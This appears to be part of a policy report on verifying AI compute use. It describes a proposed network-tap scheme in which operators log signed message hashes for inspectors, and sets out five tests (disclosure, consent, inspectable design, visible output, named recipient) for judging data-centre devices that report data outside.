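### Taps that the operator can check

Governments that sign an agreement on AI development would face this distrust in both directions. Each would want to know what the other's data centres are doing, without exposing its own companies' models. The research note by nacicankaya proposes network taps for this purpose, in four steps:

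1. The operator declares how it is using its AI computers, including the code, data and models.
2. Taps copy the traffic on chosen links. For each message they record the header, which contains details such as the sender and destination, together with the time and a hash of the contents. They sign this record and add it to a log.
3. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks entries from the log. The operator supplies the matching contents to a secure group of computers, which checks that the hashes match and that the work fits the declaration. These computers may also run some of the work again.

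The inspectors therefore hold only the headers and hashes, but could still tell if the operator had altered a stored message.

The taps are cheapest at the edge of the building, where few cables leave and traffic is light. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, nacicankaya estimates that users' traffic would total about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real figure were 100 times higher, the site would need about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each. That comes to $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre built by the AI company xAI.

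Taps inside the building cost more because the links are faster and more numerous. Taps on the storage network would cost an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 per cent as much as the data centre, and taps on the optical links between GPUs would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The taps on the GPU links could record only random samples.

Similar equipment already works where the parties distrust each other. Stock exchanges use taps to record trading traffic with precise timestamps, because regulators need complete records and some traders would prefer to hide what they did. The German stock exchange has disclosed that it uses dozens of these taps.

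The proposal protects the operator by letting it check both the tap's design and its output. The tap does only a few simple jobs, so its design can be public and the operator's engineers can take units apart before installation. The operator then puts its own optical splitter on the tap's output cable so that it can see every bit sent to the inspectors. Because the operator has the original messages, it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent the right ones. This avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust, which rival governments would find very difficult to agree on.

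An operator would still give up some privacy, because the headers show which machines communicate and when. An inspector who suspected that a message contained a particular short text could also hash that text and compare the results, the same kind of guessing that works on the scrambled passwords many BMCs disclose. Adding random data to each message before hashing would prevent this, but the operator would have to store the random data too.

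Keeping the contents would also require the operator to store users' conversations in case an inspector asked about them, which conflicts with some AI services' promises to delete conversations immediately. nacicankaya notes that the law on keeping such data will vary from case to case.

The links between GPUs are harder still. Running the same AI calculation twice can give slightly different numbers, so the hashes may not match even if the operator is honest. The taps could store the sampled data itself, but then the inspectors' equipment would hold real intermediate results from the model, and the operator would lose much of the protection that hashes provide.

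This design exists only on paper. Its cost figures are estimates, and it is not yet clear whether every optical link has enough light to spare for a splitter. nacicankaya recommends starting with a small trial on computers that only answer users' questions, using commercially available parts.

### Five tests for a device that reports

These cases suggest five things to check when an auditor finds a device sending data outside: disclosure, consent, an inspectable design, visible output and a named recipient.

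To count as authorised, monitoring has to be disclosed before anyone discovers it. A manual or contract should describe the function, what it sends, how often and to which address. Zbtlink explained its hidden program as a support tool only after VulnCheck had published its findings, which is much less convincing than if the manual had already described it.

Consent means that the operator agreed to the monitoring and can withdraw that agreement. An auditor can test whether withdrawal works by turning the monitoring off and recording traffic at the network switch. If traffic to a monitoring agent's server continues after the operator has removed the agent from the service, either the manual is wrong or something else is sending the data.

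People who rent GPUs can install Fleet Intelligence themselves, so the owner of a rack may find connections that only a customer approved. The owner should ask its customers before suspecting the hardware.

If outsiders can inspect a device's design, they can find functions that its documents omit. Public source code helps if the auditor can confirm that the installed program, and every later update, was built from it.

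An operator who can read a device's output can compare it with what the maker says the device sends. Encryption makes this harder, but with NVIDIA's agent the operator can write sample readings to a file and check whether the encrypted messages are about the right size. This would catch a large amount of extra data but could miss a few bytes. The proposed verification taps are easier to check because the operator can read their whole output.

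A named recipient is an organisation that accepts responsibility for the data, not just an address at a cloud company. The operator should also find out how long the recipient keeps the data and who else can obtain it. For example, an American court could order NVIDIA to hand over records that a foreign customer had willingly sent it.

| Case | Disclosed | Consent | Inspectable design | Visible output | Named recipient |
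|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's fleet service | Yes | Yes, and the customer can withdraw it | The agent's code is public | Yes, through local files | NVIDIA |
| Compulsory location signal | Yes, by law | Only by choosing whether to buy | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | US authorities, at least for failed checks |
| Proposed verification tap | Yes | By international agreement | Yes | Yes, in full | The inspecting party |
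| Tracker hidden in a shipment | No | No | No | No | No |
| ENDLESSDOORS | No | None that VulnCheck could find | No | Only by recording its traffic | No |

Monitoring can pass these tests and still be harmful, or fail them and still be legal. US customs officers had a search warrant when they hid a tracker in a crate in 1985, but they could not tell the people they were tracking about it. An operator who finds such a device cannot tell whether it was placed lawfully or by a criminal, and has to treat it as an implant until someone explains it.

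Consent is the hardest test for a compulsory system to pass. A company that needs the most powerful AI chips has few suppliers, so buying a chip with a location check is hardly a free choice. Governments could compensate by meeting the other four tests more fully. A location check with a published design, a short reply that the operator can read and a legal limit on who receives the result would let the authorities locate a chip without giving them a general view of the data centre.
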